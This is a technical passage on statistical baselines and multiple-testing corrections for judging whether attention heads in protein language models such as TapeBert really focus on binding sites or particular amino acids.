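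**Randomizing one layer** gives a more local test. To examine head 11-6, a researcher could randomize only the query and key matrices of layer 11. If the best head in that layer still scored high, the information would have to come from the vectors that layer 11 receives from earlier layers. Randomizing layers 1 to 10 instead would test whether the head needs those earlier computations. A drop in the score would then be harder to interpret, because layer 11 would receive vectors unlike those it was trained on and might fail for that reason alone. ProtAlbert's layers share their matrices, so the researcher must first give the chosen layer its own copy.

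**Random inputs** leave the trained layers intact. Heap and colleagues replaced the embedding at each position with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. In a protein model, this makes every histidine unrecognisable, and any remaining focus on binding sites must come from position or sequence length. The noise has to be on the right scale, however. They used numbers with a standard deviation of 1, but TapeBert's embeddings start with a standard deviation of 0.02. Unless training enlarged them greatly, noise of that size would obscure the position embeddings too.

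*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also mentions partly trained checkpoints and random rotations of the internal vectors. Checkpoints show when a head's preference appears during training. A rotation keeps the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but breaks the match between the vectors and the matrices that multiply them, so it tests whether that match matters.

### When norm-matched weights produce strong attention

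The score formula shows why matching the size of the trained weights can change the result so much. The spread is proportional to the square of *s*, because the weights enter once through the query and once through the key. If training tripled the standard deviation of TapeBert's query and key weights from 0.02 to 0.06, the spread would rise ninefold:

$$768 \times 0.06^2 \approx 2.8$$

A weight of 0.3 among 250 residues would then need a score only about three standard deviations above the mean, which about one pair in a thousand reaches. Each position has 250 possible targets, so roughly a quarter of all positions would have an outgoing arc, and the 0.3 threshold would give a usable baseline after all.

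The spread of scores that this requires depends little on sequence length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) models scores as independent draws from a normal distribution and finds that the critical scale grows as the square root of the logarithm of the length. Up to a constant factor, the scale is about 2.3 for 250 residues and 2.5 for 512. TapeBert's scores would reach a spread of 2.3 if its weights had a standard deviation of 0.055.

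Strong attention in a random-weight transformer carries no biological information. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* describes networks whose initial query and key weights are so large that each position attends to a few others in "random, semantically meaningless patterns". The paper calls this entropy collapse and finds that such networks fail to train. Standard initialization keeps attention scores small partly to avoid it. The flat attention of an untrained model is therefore the result of a design choice that makes training possible, and it is not the only pattern that chance can produce.

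The calculation does not guarantee that a norm-matched TapeBert would have arcs. A trained head can reach high scores with weights of ordinary size if its query and key matrices have become aligned, so that certain queries and keys point in the same direction. Random draws preserve the size of the matrices but not this alignment. Layer normalisation also has learned scaling factors, which can raise or lower every score. Settling the question requires building the norm-matched model and counting its arcs.

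If the random model still has too few arcs, a researcher can multiply each random head's scores by a constant until the head has about as many arcs as the trained head of the same rank. This matches the sharpness of attention directly but no longer matches the weights.

Norm-matching changes the preferences of random heads as well as their sharpness. The biases, constants added to each query and key, are all zero in a step-0 TapeBert but usually nonzero after training, so matching trained norms usually gives random heads nonzero biases. A random query bias adds the same vector to the query at every position, so the head favors certain residues wherever it attends from. The best norm-matched head could therefore score well above the background, and a researcher needs to know how far above before judging a figure like 48.2%.

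### Why random head 11-6 is the wrong comparison

Head 11-6 of the random model shares only its name with trained head 11-6, so there is no particular reason to compare the two. The TapeBert code computes the queries of a whole layer with a single 768 by 768 weight matrix and cuts the output into 12 slices of 64 entries, one per head. Before training, all the weights come from the same distribution, so the sixth slice has no property that the fifth or seventh lacks.

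The number 6 identifies a head with a particular behaviour only because that head developed the behaviour during training. A second training run from a different random start might produce a similar head at another position or in another layer.

Comparing trained head 11-6 with head 11-6 of a random model is also unfair, because the trained head is the best of 144 and the random head is an arbitrary pick. Suppose the scores of a random model's heads average 4.8% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An arbitrary head will score about 4.8%, but the best of 144 will score about 7.4%. A trained model with no real preference for binding sites could also have a best head at 7.4%, which would look high next to the arbitrary random head's 4.8%.

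The counterpart of the best trained head is the best random head in the whole network. If a researcher had decided in advance to study only layer 11, it would be the best random head in that layer. Unlike heads within a layer, the layers of a random model differ, because deeper layers receive vectors that have been through more mixing.

Norm-matching can make a random head's label slightly meaningful. Heap and colleagues matched whole matrices, so all heads in a random layer have weights of the same typical size, even if the trained heads do not. If a researcher matched each 64-entry slice separately, random head 11-6 would have weights as large as those of trained head 11-6. It would then be a fair control for that head's sharpness, but still the wrong control for a head chosen as the best of 144.

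### A procedure for a random-weight baseline

1. Choose the statistic before looking at any results. Use the weighted form, top arcs, or both. Use arcs above 0.3 only if the random heads reach the minimum of 100 that Vig and colleagues set.
2. Choose the randomisation that fits the claim. Step-0 weights are enough for the claim that training changed the attention. The claim that a head found binding sites needs at least norm-matched weights with the trained embeddings.
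3. Draw the weights from a recorded random seed. Run the model on the same proteins as the trained model, with the same labels, the same maximum length and the same treatment of special markers. Switch off dropout, the random deletion of weights during training.
4. Measure the spread of the scores or count the arcs, and compare the result with the trained model. If the random attention is much flatter, match the norms or rescale the scores and start again.
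5. Score every head, and save all the scores as well as the highest one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with at least 100 different seeds. A single random model gives only one highest score, and that score depends on which residues its heads happened to favour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 random networks in each of its tests, which allows a p-value as low as about 0.01.
7. Compare the trained model's highest score with the 100 highest random scores, and its average head with the random averages. In TapeBert the average head is at 13.2%, so the second comparison would show whether the general excess over the 4.8% background needs training at all.

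## What does shuffling the attention weights control for?

Shuffling the attention weights controls for how concentrated a head's attention is and for which proteins its high weights fall in. It cannot show whether the head's attention pattern comes from training, or which of two things the pattern tracks, binding sites or certain amino acids.

Vig and colleagues built this null model from the trained model's own attention, after a model with random weights produced no arcs to count. For each head and source position, they randomly shuffled the attention weights among the targets. In their example, the weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 could become 0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The position still has one weight above the 0.3 threshold, so it still sends one arc, but to the second position instead of the fourth.

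Shuffling preserves everything that depends only on the sizes of the weights. Each position's attention is as peaked as before, and each head has the same number of arcs in each protein. Shuffling removes any tendency of the arcs to point to particular places, such as binding sites, cysteines or the next residue in the chain.

Anyone repeating the procedure should remove the special markers before shuffling. Otherwise, a large weight on the closing marker could move to a residue and create an arc that the trained head did not have.

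### The expected score of a shuffled head

Suppose that protein *x* has *L<sub>x</sub>* residues, that *K<sub>x</sub>* of them are annotated, and that a head has *n<sub>x</sub>* arcs in it. After shuffling, each arc is equally likely to land on any residue, so it hits an annotated one with probability *d<sub>x</sub>* = *K<sub>x</sub>*/*L<sub>x</sub>*, the protein's site density. The total number of arcs stays fixed, so the expected score is

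$$E[p_{\text{arc}}] = \frac{\sum_x n_x d_x}{\sum_x n_x}$$

This is an average of the site densities in which each protein counts in proportion to its arcs. The background frequency averages the same densities, but each protein counts in proportion to its number of pairs:

$$\text{background} = \frac{\sum_x L_x^2 \, d_x}{\sum_x L_x^2}$$

The two averages can differ greatly, as an invented dataset of two proteins shows.

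| | Residues | Sites | Site density | Pairs | Arcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein A | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10,000 | 90 |
| Protein B | 300 | 3 | 1% | 90,000 | 10 |

Protein A has 10% of the pairs but 90% of the arcs. The background is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%, while the shuffled expectation is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%. A head with no preference for sites within either protein would score almost five times the background, because most of its arcs are in the protein where sites are more common.

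The weighted form of the statistic mostly avoids this problem. Every shuffled head would score about 3.25%, the fraction of the 400 residues that are sites. Excluding the special markers can shift this score somewhat, because some positions then have less weight left for residues than others.

The formula gives the exact average of the shuffled scores, so a researcher needs random shuffles only to measure how much the scores vary around it.

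### Attention to each amino acid, before and after shuffling

The clearest published numbers for this null come from an analysis by Vig and colleagues that labels each residue with its amino-acid type. For each of the 20 amino acids, they list TapeBert's highest-scoring head before and after shuffling. They call the shuffled version "TapeBert-Random", although its attention weights come from the trained model. The table below gives half of their results, with the ratios added.

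| Amino acid | Background | Highest shuffled head | Highest trained head | Trained ÷ background | Trained ÷ shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cysteine | 1.3% | 9.3% | 83.2% | 64 | 8.9 |
| Tryptophan | 1.3% | 3.0% | 68.1% | 52 | 23 |
| Methionine | 2.3% | 6.2% | 73.5% | 32 | 12 |
| Histidine | 2.7% | 5.4% | 56.7% | 21 | 11 |
| Proline | 4.6% | 7.6% | 98.3% | 21 | 13 |
| Glycine | 7.1% | 14.6% | 98.1% | 14 | 6.7 |
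| Valine | 6.8% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Threonine | 5.4% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9% | 11.8% | 16.2% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Most of the trained preferences are far stronger than any that shuffling produces. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, at least one trained head sends more than 25% of its arcs to that amino acid, while no shuffled head sends more than 15.0% to any amino acid.

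The highest shuffled head is above the background for all 20 amino acids. It is 1.5 to 2.7 times the background for 19 of them and seven times for cysteine. Cysteine's top trained head is enriched 64-fold over the background but only 9-fold over the highest shuffled head.

### Why shuffled heads exceed the background

Small arc counts probably explain much of the excess. Vig and colleagues required at least 100 arcs per head. In a head with exactly 100, the share going to an amino acid with frequency *f* has a standard deviation of

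$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{100}}$$

if the arcs land independently. For every amino acid except cysteine, the highest shuffled share is between 1.2 and 3.3 of these standard deviations above the background. The best of 144 heads could reach that by luck if many of them had close to 100 arcs.

Cysteine's shuffled share is about seven standard deviations above its background. A head with 100 arcs would reach that share by chance about once in 100,000 tries, so chance probably doesn't explain it, even with 144 heads. Tryptophan has the same background of 1.3%, but its highest share in any shuffled head is only 3.0%.

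The more likely explanation for cysteine is that most of the arcs are in proteins with many cysteines, as with proteins A and B. An expected score of 9.3% would mean that the head's arcs lie in proteins where, on average, about one residue in 11 is a cysteine.

Such proteins exist because cysteine is spread very unevenly. Wiedemann, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Cysteines and Disulfide Bonds as Structure-Forming Units*, counted cysteines in 561,176 reviewed entries of UniProt, a protein database. Cysteine made up 1.38% of all residues, close to the background in Vig and colleagues' data, but 17% of the proteins had none and some short toxins were more than 40% cysteine. A less extreme protein, with 60 residues and three disulfide bonds, still needs at least six cysteines, or 10% of its length.

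Short chains may contribute to the effect, since arcs probably form more easily in them. Tiessen, Pérez-Rodríguez and Delaye-Arredondo (2012) found in *Mathematical modeling and comparison of protein size distribution* that cysteine's share of residues falls as proteins get longer. *The Abundance of Short Proteins in the Mammalian Proteome* reports that the most marked difference in composition between short and long mammalian proteins is an excess of cysteine in the short ones.

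Head 11-6 has the highest share for cysteine both before and after shuffling. If shuffled rankings were random, the same head would rank first both times for a given amino acid with probability 1 in 144. A head that attends to cysteine will have most of its arcs in proteins that contain it, and the shuffle preserves that pattern.

Head 11-6 also has the highest shuffled score for histidine, at twice the background. Wiedemann and colleagues found histidine more often than expected near cysteines in human proteins, and suggest that this may reflect zinc fingers, small structures that hold a zinc ion. Arcs concentrated in such proteins would raise both shuffled scores. Protein length alone would not explain the histidine result, because short mammalian proteins contain less histidine than long ones.

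Because the same head comes first both times, cysteine's 64-fold enrichment splits neatly into two factors:

$$\frac{83.2}{1.3} = \frac{9.3}{1.3} \times \frac{83.2}{9.3} \approx 7.2 \times 8.9$$

The 7.2 reflects which proteins contain the head's arcs. The 8.9 reflects where the arcs point within those proteins, so it is the right figure for the claim that the head picks out cysteines within a sequence. But training may be why the arcs are mainly in cysteine-rich proteins, and the shuffled-attention null counts all of that effect as background.

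### Glutamine and the limits of the comparison

In TapeBert, the top trained head for glutamine, 11-7, sends 7.1% of its arcs to that amino acid. This is significantly above the 3.8% background (p < 0.00001), even after Vig and colleagues corrected for the number of heads. The highest shuffled head, 12-1, reaches 9.2%. Head 11-7 therefore counts as a glutamine head when compared with the background, even though a shuffled head sends glutamine a larger share of its arcs.

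Small arc counts could produce this contradiction. If arcs were independent, head 11-7 would need roughly 1,000 of them for a share of 7.1% to be so significant. A shuffled head with only 100 arcs can reach 9% by chance, and about two would do so if all 144 heads had 100 arcs.

An excess of arcs in short proteins is a less likely explanation here, because Tiessen and colleagues found that glutamine's share of amino acids rises with protein length. A few glutamine-rich proteins with many arcs could still have raised head 12-1's score.

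Head 11-7's own shuffled score would be a fairer baseline for its preference within proteins, because it would be calculated from the same number of arcs in the same proteins, whereas head 12-1 may differ in both. The highest shuffled head is a better comparison for the claim that some head in the model prefers glutamine, because it accounts for the search over heads.

### Binding sites and modifications

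Vig and colleagues also chart the ten highest shuffled heads of each model for binding sites and for modifications. By the formula, arc weighting is very unlikely to explain the whole 48.2% for binding sites, because the arcs would have to lie in proteins where almost half of all residues are sites. But it could explain part of it. If head 11-6's arcs were in proteins with an average site density of 10%, the tenfold enrichment over the 4.8% background would fall to about fivefold.

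The 80-fold figure for modifications could fall further. Suppose the proteins that contain head 11-6's arcs are 9.3% cysteine, half of these cysteines form disulfide bonds, and the labels count those as modifications. The density of modified residues would then be at least 4.65%, and the head's 64% would be at most 14 times the shuffled expectation. These densities are assumptions, but a researcher could easily check them by using the code that Vig and colleagues published to count the head's arcs in every protein and calculate both baselines.

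### Similarity between amino acids

The shuffled null gives its clearest result in a test that doesn't depend on picking the best head. Vig and colleagues asked whether heads treat similar amino acids alike. To compare histidine with tyrosine, for example, they listed the share of attention each receives from every head and calculated the correlation between the two lists.

They did this for every pair of amino acids and compared the results with BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid can replace another in a protein. Its scores come from aligned sequences of related proteins. The table below gives the correlation between attention similarity and BLOSUM62.

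| Model | Trained attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| ProtBert | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| ProtAlbert | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| ProtXLNet | 0.71 | 0.21 |

In four of the five models, the correlation disappears after shuffling, so the number of arcs per protein cannot explain it. This is good evidence that where the heads attend reflects chemical or evolutionary similarity between amino acids. The result also holds with a different statistic, since the first version of the study used the weighted form and reported a correlation of 0.80 for TapeBert.

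ProtXLNet's 0.21 may be due to arc weighting. If two amino acids are common in the same proteins, their shuffled shares will rise and fall together from head to head. That would produce a positive correlation if interchangeable amino acids also tend to be common in the same proteins. The 0.21 could also be due to chance. It would be about three standard errors from zero if the 190 pairs were independent, but each amino acid appears in 19 pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

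### Heads that send many arcs to one residue

Shuffling each source position separately also makes the null too easy to beat. In a trained head, many positions often attend to the same residue. *Induction Meets Biology* shows this in ESM-3, where heads biased towards certain amino acids appear as vertical lines in an attention map. Shuffling each position separately scatters the attention weights, so these lines disappear.

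Separate shuffling keeps the average score the same but makes the spread much too small. In protein A, which has 90 arcs and a site density of 10%, it gives an average of 9 hits with a standard deviation of about 2.8. If all 90 arcs instead point to one randomly chosen residue, there is a 10% chance of 90 hits and a 90% chance of none. The average is still 9, but the standard deviation is 27. A head with 90 hits would be more than 28 standard deviations above the average under separate shuffling, yet it would occur one time in ten if the arcs stayed together.

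This is an example of what Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2014) call the null complexity principle. In *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data*, they argue that null models which preserve more of the original data usually give larger p-values. They illustrate this by testing whether heads are unusually common among the first 100 of a long series of coin tosses. A researcher could shuffle the tosses one at a time or in consecutive pairs. If neighbouring tosses tend to agree, shuffling in pairs preserves some of that agreement, so the number of heads in the first 100 varies more and a high count is less surprising. The principle fails if neighbouring tosses tend to alternate, because shuffling in pairs then gives smaller p-values.

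A stricter shuffle would apply the same permutation to every source position in a protein, so arcs that shared a target would still share one. This is equivalent to leaving the attention unchanged and permuting the labels.

*ICAN*, a study of a model that predicts which drugs bind to which proteins, randomised the labels in this way. Across 160 drug–protein pairs, an average of 2.02 of the 30 positions with the most attention in each protein were known binding sites. With randomly generated binding sites, the average over 10,000 simulations was 1.64, with a standard deviation of 0.119. The observed overlap is about 3.2 standard deviations above chance but only 23% higher, so the link between attention and binding sites is statistically clear but weak.

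Moving each label independently can also make the null too easy to beat if the real labels form clusters. Ferkingstad and colleagues found clustering in several kinds of genomic data, so the problem matters for genome language models too. One remedy is to shift all the labels along the sequence by the same random distance, which preserves the gaps between them.

### What the shuffled null cannot test

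The shuffled-attention null cannot show that training was necessary, because it involves no untrained network. Suppose a random-weight head favours histidine, and histidine is common at binding sites. Shuffling that head's attention would lower its score, so the head would score above its shuffled null even though it was never trained.

*Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* compared the outputs of individual heads in BERT with activity in the brain's language regions, using two controls. One control shuffled the output features among the heads of each layer, to test whether the match depended on how the model divides those features between heads. The other used a BERT with random weights, to test whether the match depended on learning. The head-by-head match effectively disappeared in both cases. Neither control could have replaced the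 other, and the same is true of shuffled attention and random weights in protein models.

The shuffle also cannot separate a preference for binding sites from a preference for the amino acids common there, because it destroys both. This matters for head 11-6, which scores highest in TapeBert for both binding sites and modifications and sends 83.2% of its arcs to cysteine.

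## How do corrections for many heads change which ones count as significant?

Correcting for the number of heads mainly rules out weak scores from heads with few arcs. For a head with 10,000 arcs, correcting for all 144 heads in TapeBert raises the share of its arcs that must point to sites to be significant from 5.2% to only 5.6%, against a background of 4.8%. Dependence between arcs can raise this threshold more, because many positions in a protein often attend to the same residue. The 10,000 arcs may then carry no more information than 200 independent ones, which would put the corrected threshold at about 10%.

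Vig and colleagues corrected for the number of heads, but their test treats attention arcs as independent. Head 11-6, at 48.2%, would remain significant under almost any assumption about dependence, but heads that score between 6% and 15% might not.

### Testing one head against the background

The study uses a two-proportion z-test, which compares a head's share of arcs on annotated positions with the same share among all possible pairs. Let *n* be the number of arcs, *N* the number of pairs, *p̂* the head's share and *p*<sub>0</sub> the background. With *p̄* as the share in arcs and pairs combined, the test statistic is

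$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)}} \approx \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The approximation works because 5,000 proteins contain hundreds of millions of pairs. The term 1/*N* is then negligible, and *p̄* almost equals the background.

The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between a head's share and the background if each arc hits a site with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, independently of the others. For binding sites, it is 2.1 percentage points with 100 arcs and 0.21 points with 10,000. Under those assumptions, *z* roughly follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The test is two-sided, so it also flags heads whose share is well below the background.

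Vig and colleagues report p < 0.00001 after correction for each model's ten highest heads, but heads with very different shares can meet that threshold. In TapeBert, it requires a *z* of about 5.4, which a head with 10,000 arcs reaches at a share of 6.0%. A head with a share of 48.2% has a *z* of about 20 even with the minimum of 100 arcs.

Any error in the background also affects the test. In the earlier example of two proteins, a head with 100 arcs and no preference for sites had an expected share of 9.1% against a background of 1.9%, so its *z* would be about 5.3. No correction for the number of heads fixes this, but a researcher can replace the background with the head's own shuffled expectation.

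### Why the best of many heads needs a higher bar

Suppose none of TapeBert's 144 heads has a real preference for binding sites. Testing each at the 5% level will still flag about seven of them on average. If the heads are independent, the probability of at least one false positive among *m* tests at level α is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m = 1 - 0.95^{144} > 99.9\%$$

This probability is the family-wise error rate. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* uses the same formula and gives a rate of 40% for ten tests.

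A researcher who looks through all the heads and tests only the highest has the same problem. If no head has a real effect, the highest of 144 independent *z* values is typically about 2.6, which would give a p-value of about 0.01 in a single planned test.

The Bonferroni correction tests each head at level α/*m* instead of α. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities:

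$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le \sum_{h=1}^{m} \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the heads depend on one another. If they are independent, the rate is 4.9%, so the correction is barely stricter than necessary. If they behave alike, the rate falls well below 5% and the test misses real effects. ProtAlbert is the extreme case because its layers share matrices. If heads with the same number scored identically in all 12 layers, there would be only 64 distinct tests, and the critical *z* could drop from 3.99 to 3.36.

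| Tests in the family | Expected false positives without correction | Bonferroni level for each test | Critical *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.96 |
| 144 (heads in TapeBert) | 7.2 | 0.00035 | 3.58 |
| 480 (ProtBert, ProtBert-BFD or ProtXLNet) | 24 | 0.00010 | 3.88 |
| 768 (ProtAlbert) | 38 | 0.000065 | 3.99 |
| 2,352 (all five models) | 118 | 0.000021 | 4.25 |
| 61,152 (all five models, 26 properties) | 3,058 | 0.0000008 | 4.93 |

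### Which tests belong in the family

Vig and colleagues set *m* to the number of heads in a model, so the 5% error rate applies separately to each property in each model. Their study covers 26 properties: contacts, binding sites, modifications, three kinds of local structure and 20 amino acids. Testing each property in every head of all five models would take 61,152 tests.

The right family of tests depends on the claim. For the claim that TapeBert has a head focused on binding sites, correcting for 144 tests is enough, provided the researcher chose that model and property in advance. If a hit for any property in any model would have supported the paper's conclusion, the family should include the tests of every property in every model. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooling brain scans from many research groups, likewise recommends correcting for the different measurements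 and hypotheses in a study as well as for the many locations in each image.

Studies of attention differ in which tests they correct for. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, used a Bonferroni correction over all 144 heads of BERT. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tracks how heads develop during training, corrected across all heads and all saved checkpoints, because searching over checkpoints also creates many chances of a false positive.

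Papers don't always report every test. The two versions of the protein study, for example, used different thresholds. A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports only the most favourable one has increased the number of tests that the correction must account for. Bonferroni overcorrects in this case because it counts each threshold as a full test, even though scores at neighbouring thresholds are closely related.

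### How little the correction does with many arcs

The number of arcs affects which heads are significant more than the choice of family does. The table gives the share above which a head is significant, assuming a background of 4.8% and independent arcs.

| Arcs | One test | 144 tests | 61,152 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0% | 12.5% | 15.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.84% | 4.88% | 4.91% |

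Correcting for 61,152 tests instead of one multiplies the critical *z* by 2.5, while increasing the number of arcs from 100 to 10,000 divides the standard error by ten. With a million arcs, even a head at 4.9% is significant after correction for 144 heads.

The average head in TapeBert sends 13.2% of its arcs to binding sites, and a head with that share would pass the corrected test with only 100 arcs. In ProtXLNet the average is 6.2%, and a head with that share would pass with about 3,500 arcs. The corrected test therefore does little to separate specialised heads from ordinary ones, as TapeBert's glutamine head showed.

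At 100 arcs, the 12.5% threshold is too low. The expected background count is only 4.8 hits, and the distribution of counts this small has a longer upper tail than the normal curve. The exact binomial probability of 13 or more hits is about 0.0010, six times the normal approximation. If all 144 heads had 100 arcs, the chance of at least one false positive on the high side would be about 14%. An exact test would require 15 hits.

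### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and always rejects at least as many null hypotheses. As *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes it, the researcher sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*K*, the next with α/(*K* − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

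The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the results called significant. It ranks the *K* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k*α/*K*, and counts the first *k* results as significant. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which is about 5.6 for 144 heads. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* gives both formulas.

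Suppose the five smallest p-values among 144 heads are those below, and all the others exceed 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.000347 throughout.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000347 | 0.000347 | 0.000063 |
| 2 | 0.00030 | 0.000350 | 0.000694 | 0.000125 |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.000352 | 0.001042 | 0.000188 |
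| 4 | 0.00120 | 0.000355 | 0.001389 | 0.000250 |
| 5 | 0.00170 | 0.000357 | 0.001736 | 0.000313 |

Bonferroni counts two heads as significant, Holm three, Benjamini–Hochberg five and Benjamini–Yekutieli one. According to *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), the guarantees of Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli hold under any dependence between tests. This matters here because the heads process the same proteins and share earlier layers, so their tests can be dependent.

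If the claim is that a particular head focuses on binding sites, the family-wise error rate is the right one to control, because a false positive would invalidate the claim. The false discovery rate suits a search for candidate heads to study further. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends it for this kind of screening in genetics and brain imaging, followed by stricter tests.

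The guarantee applies on average over many studies, not to any single list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which screens features extracted from language models, suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That claim is too strong, because the share of false positives in a single list can exceed 10%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold also loosens as more heads pass. If 100 of 144 heads are significant, the threshold for the hundredth is p ≤ 0.035, or a *z* of 2.1. Given TapeBert's high average, many of its heads could pass, and the correction would then have little effect.

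### Arcs in the same protein are not independent

All these procedures require valid p-values. The z-test provides them only if the arcs are independent, which they rarely are. Vig and colleagues illustrate head 7-1 with HIV-1 protease, where the head attends mainly to a single glycine at position 27. If 80 positions send an arc to that glycine, the z-test counts 80 hits, although all of them depend on a single database annotation that marks the glycine as a binding site.

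Lazic (2010) calls this mistake pseudoreplication in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found it in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to tell.

The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs. Suppose each protein has *m* arcs, each arc's hit-or-miss outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same protein have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of hits in a protein is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

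$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + \rho(m-1)]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many students are needed in a trial that assigns whole seminar groups to a treatment. Dividing the number of arcs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations.

For a head with 10,000 arcs, 100 per protein, and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5. The effective number of observations is 10,000/50.5, or about 198. With 144 heads, the bar rises from 5.6% to

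$$4.8\% + 3.58 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.048 \times 0.952}{198}} \approx 10.2\%$$

Two favoured residues per protein are enough to produce a correlation of 0.5. If 50 arcs go to each, about half of all pairs of arcs share a target, and arcs with the same target always hit or miss together. The table assumes that different residues are annotated independently.

| Residues that share a protein's 100 arcs | Correlation | Design effect | Effective observations | Bar for 144 heads |
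|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10 | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 | 10.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 12.5% |

Unequal numbers of arcs make the loss worse. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula that allows for this:

$$1 + \rho\,[(cv^2 + 1)\,m - 1]$$

Here *m* is the mean number of arcs per protein and *cv* is the standard deviation of that number divided by *m*. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the design effect at a correlation of 0.5 doubles to 100.5, and the bar rises to 12.5%.

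Related proteins also repeat the same evidence, because they often have the same binding site at corresponding positions, and a head that attends to it in one will probably attend to it in the others. Suppose the 100 proteins in the example form 20 families of five near-identical members. The 198 effective observations then fall to about 40, and the significance threshold rises to roughly 17%. ProtXLNet's best head, at 15.1%, would no longer pass if its arcs had this structure.

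TapeBert's best head, 11-6, would still be significant after allowing for dependence among its attention arcs. If each independent observation has a 4.8% chance of being a hit, the probability of at least five hits in ten is about 1 in 19,000. A two-sided Bonferroni correction for 144 heads requires a probability below about 1 in 5,800 in the upper tail. Ten independent observations with a hit rate near 48% would therefore be enough, and head 11-6's arcs almost certainly contain more information than that. Dependence could undermine claims about weaker heads, including the claim that attention targets binding sites in most layers.

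Clustering also has sizeable effects in real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors for language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error was 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages and 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent. Accounting for shared passages made the variance about nine times larger, so the questions gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions.

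### Resampling whole proteins

Miller's formula carries over directly if arcs take the place of questions and proteins the place of passages. Let *h<sub>x</sub>* be the number of hits and *n<sub>x</sub>* the number of arcs in protein *x*. The standard error of a head's share is then

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_x (h_x - \hat{p}\,n_x)^2}}{\sum_x n_x}$$

Each protein contributes one term, however many arcs it has. The term is large if the protein's arcs all hit or miss together, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate ρ. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes standard errors of this kind.

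A bootstrap does the same job by simulation and extends easily to protein families:

1. Group the proteins into families by sequence similarity.
2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset. Keep every protein and arc in each family drawn.
3. Calculate the head's share and its expected share after shuffling, both for the drawn proteins, and record the difference.
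4. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the head's preference within proteins.

The bootstrap takes little compute because the model has to process each protein only once. It becomes unreliable when a few families supply most of the arcs. A Bonferroni interval for 144 heads also depends on the most extreme 1 in 5,800 resamples at each end, so even 100,000 resamples leave only about 17 beyond each limit.

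A researcher can check the whole test by running it on data where the null hypothesis is true by construction. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* did this by repeatedly splitting normal mice into two groups and comparing their brain images, so every significant difference was a false positive. One standard method, which assumes a particular form of dependence between neighbouring pixels, had a family-wise error rate of 62% instead of the intended 5%. Permutation tests always kept to the intended rate. For attention heads, the equivalent check would be to move the binding-site labels at random within each protein and count how often the z-test flags a head.

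### Testing against random networks

A bootstrap measures how much a head's score depends on the choice of proteins. To find out whether random weights could produce the score, a researcher needs a Monte Carlo test, which compares the trained network with *B* random ones. If *b* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

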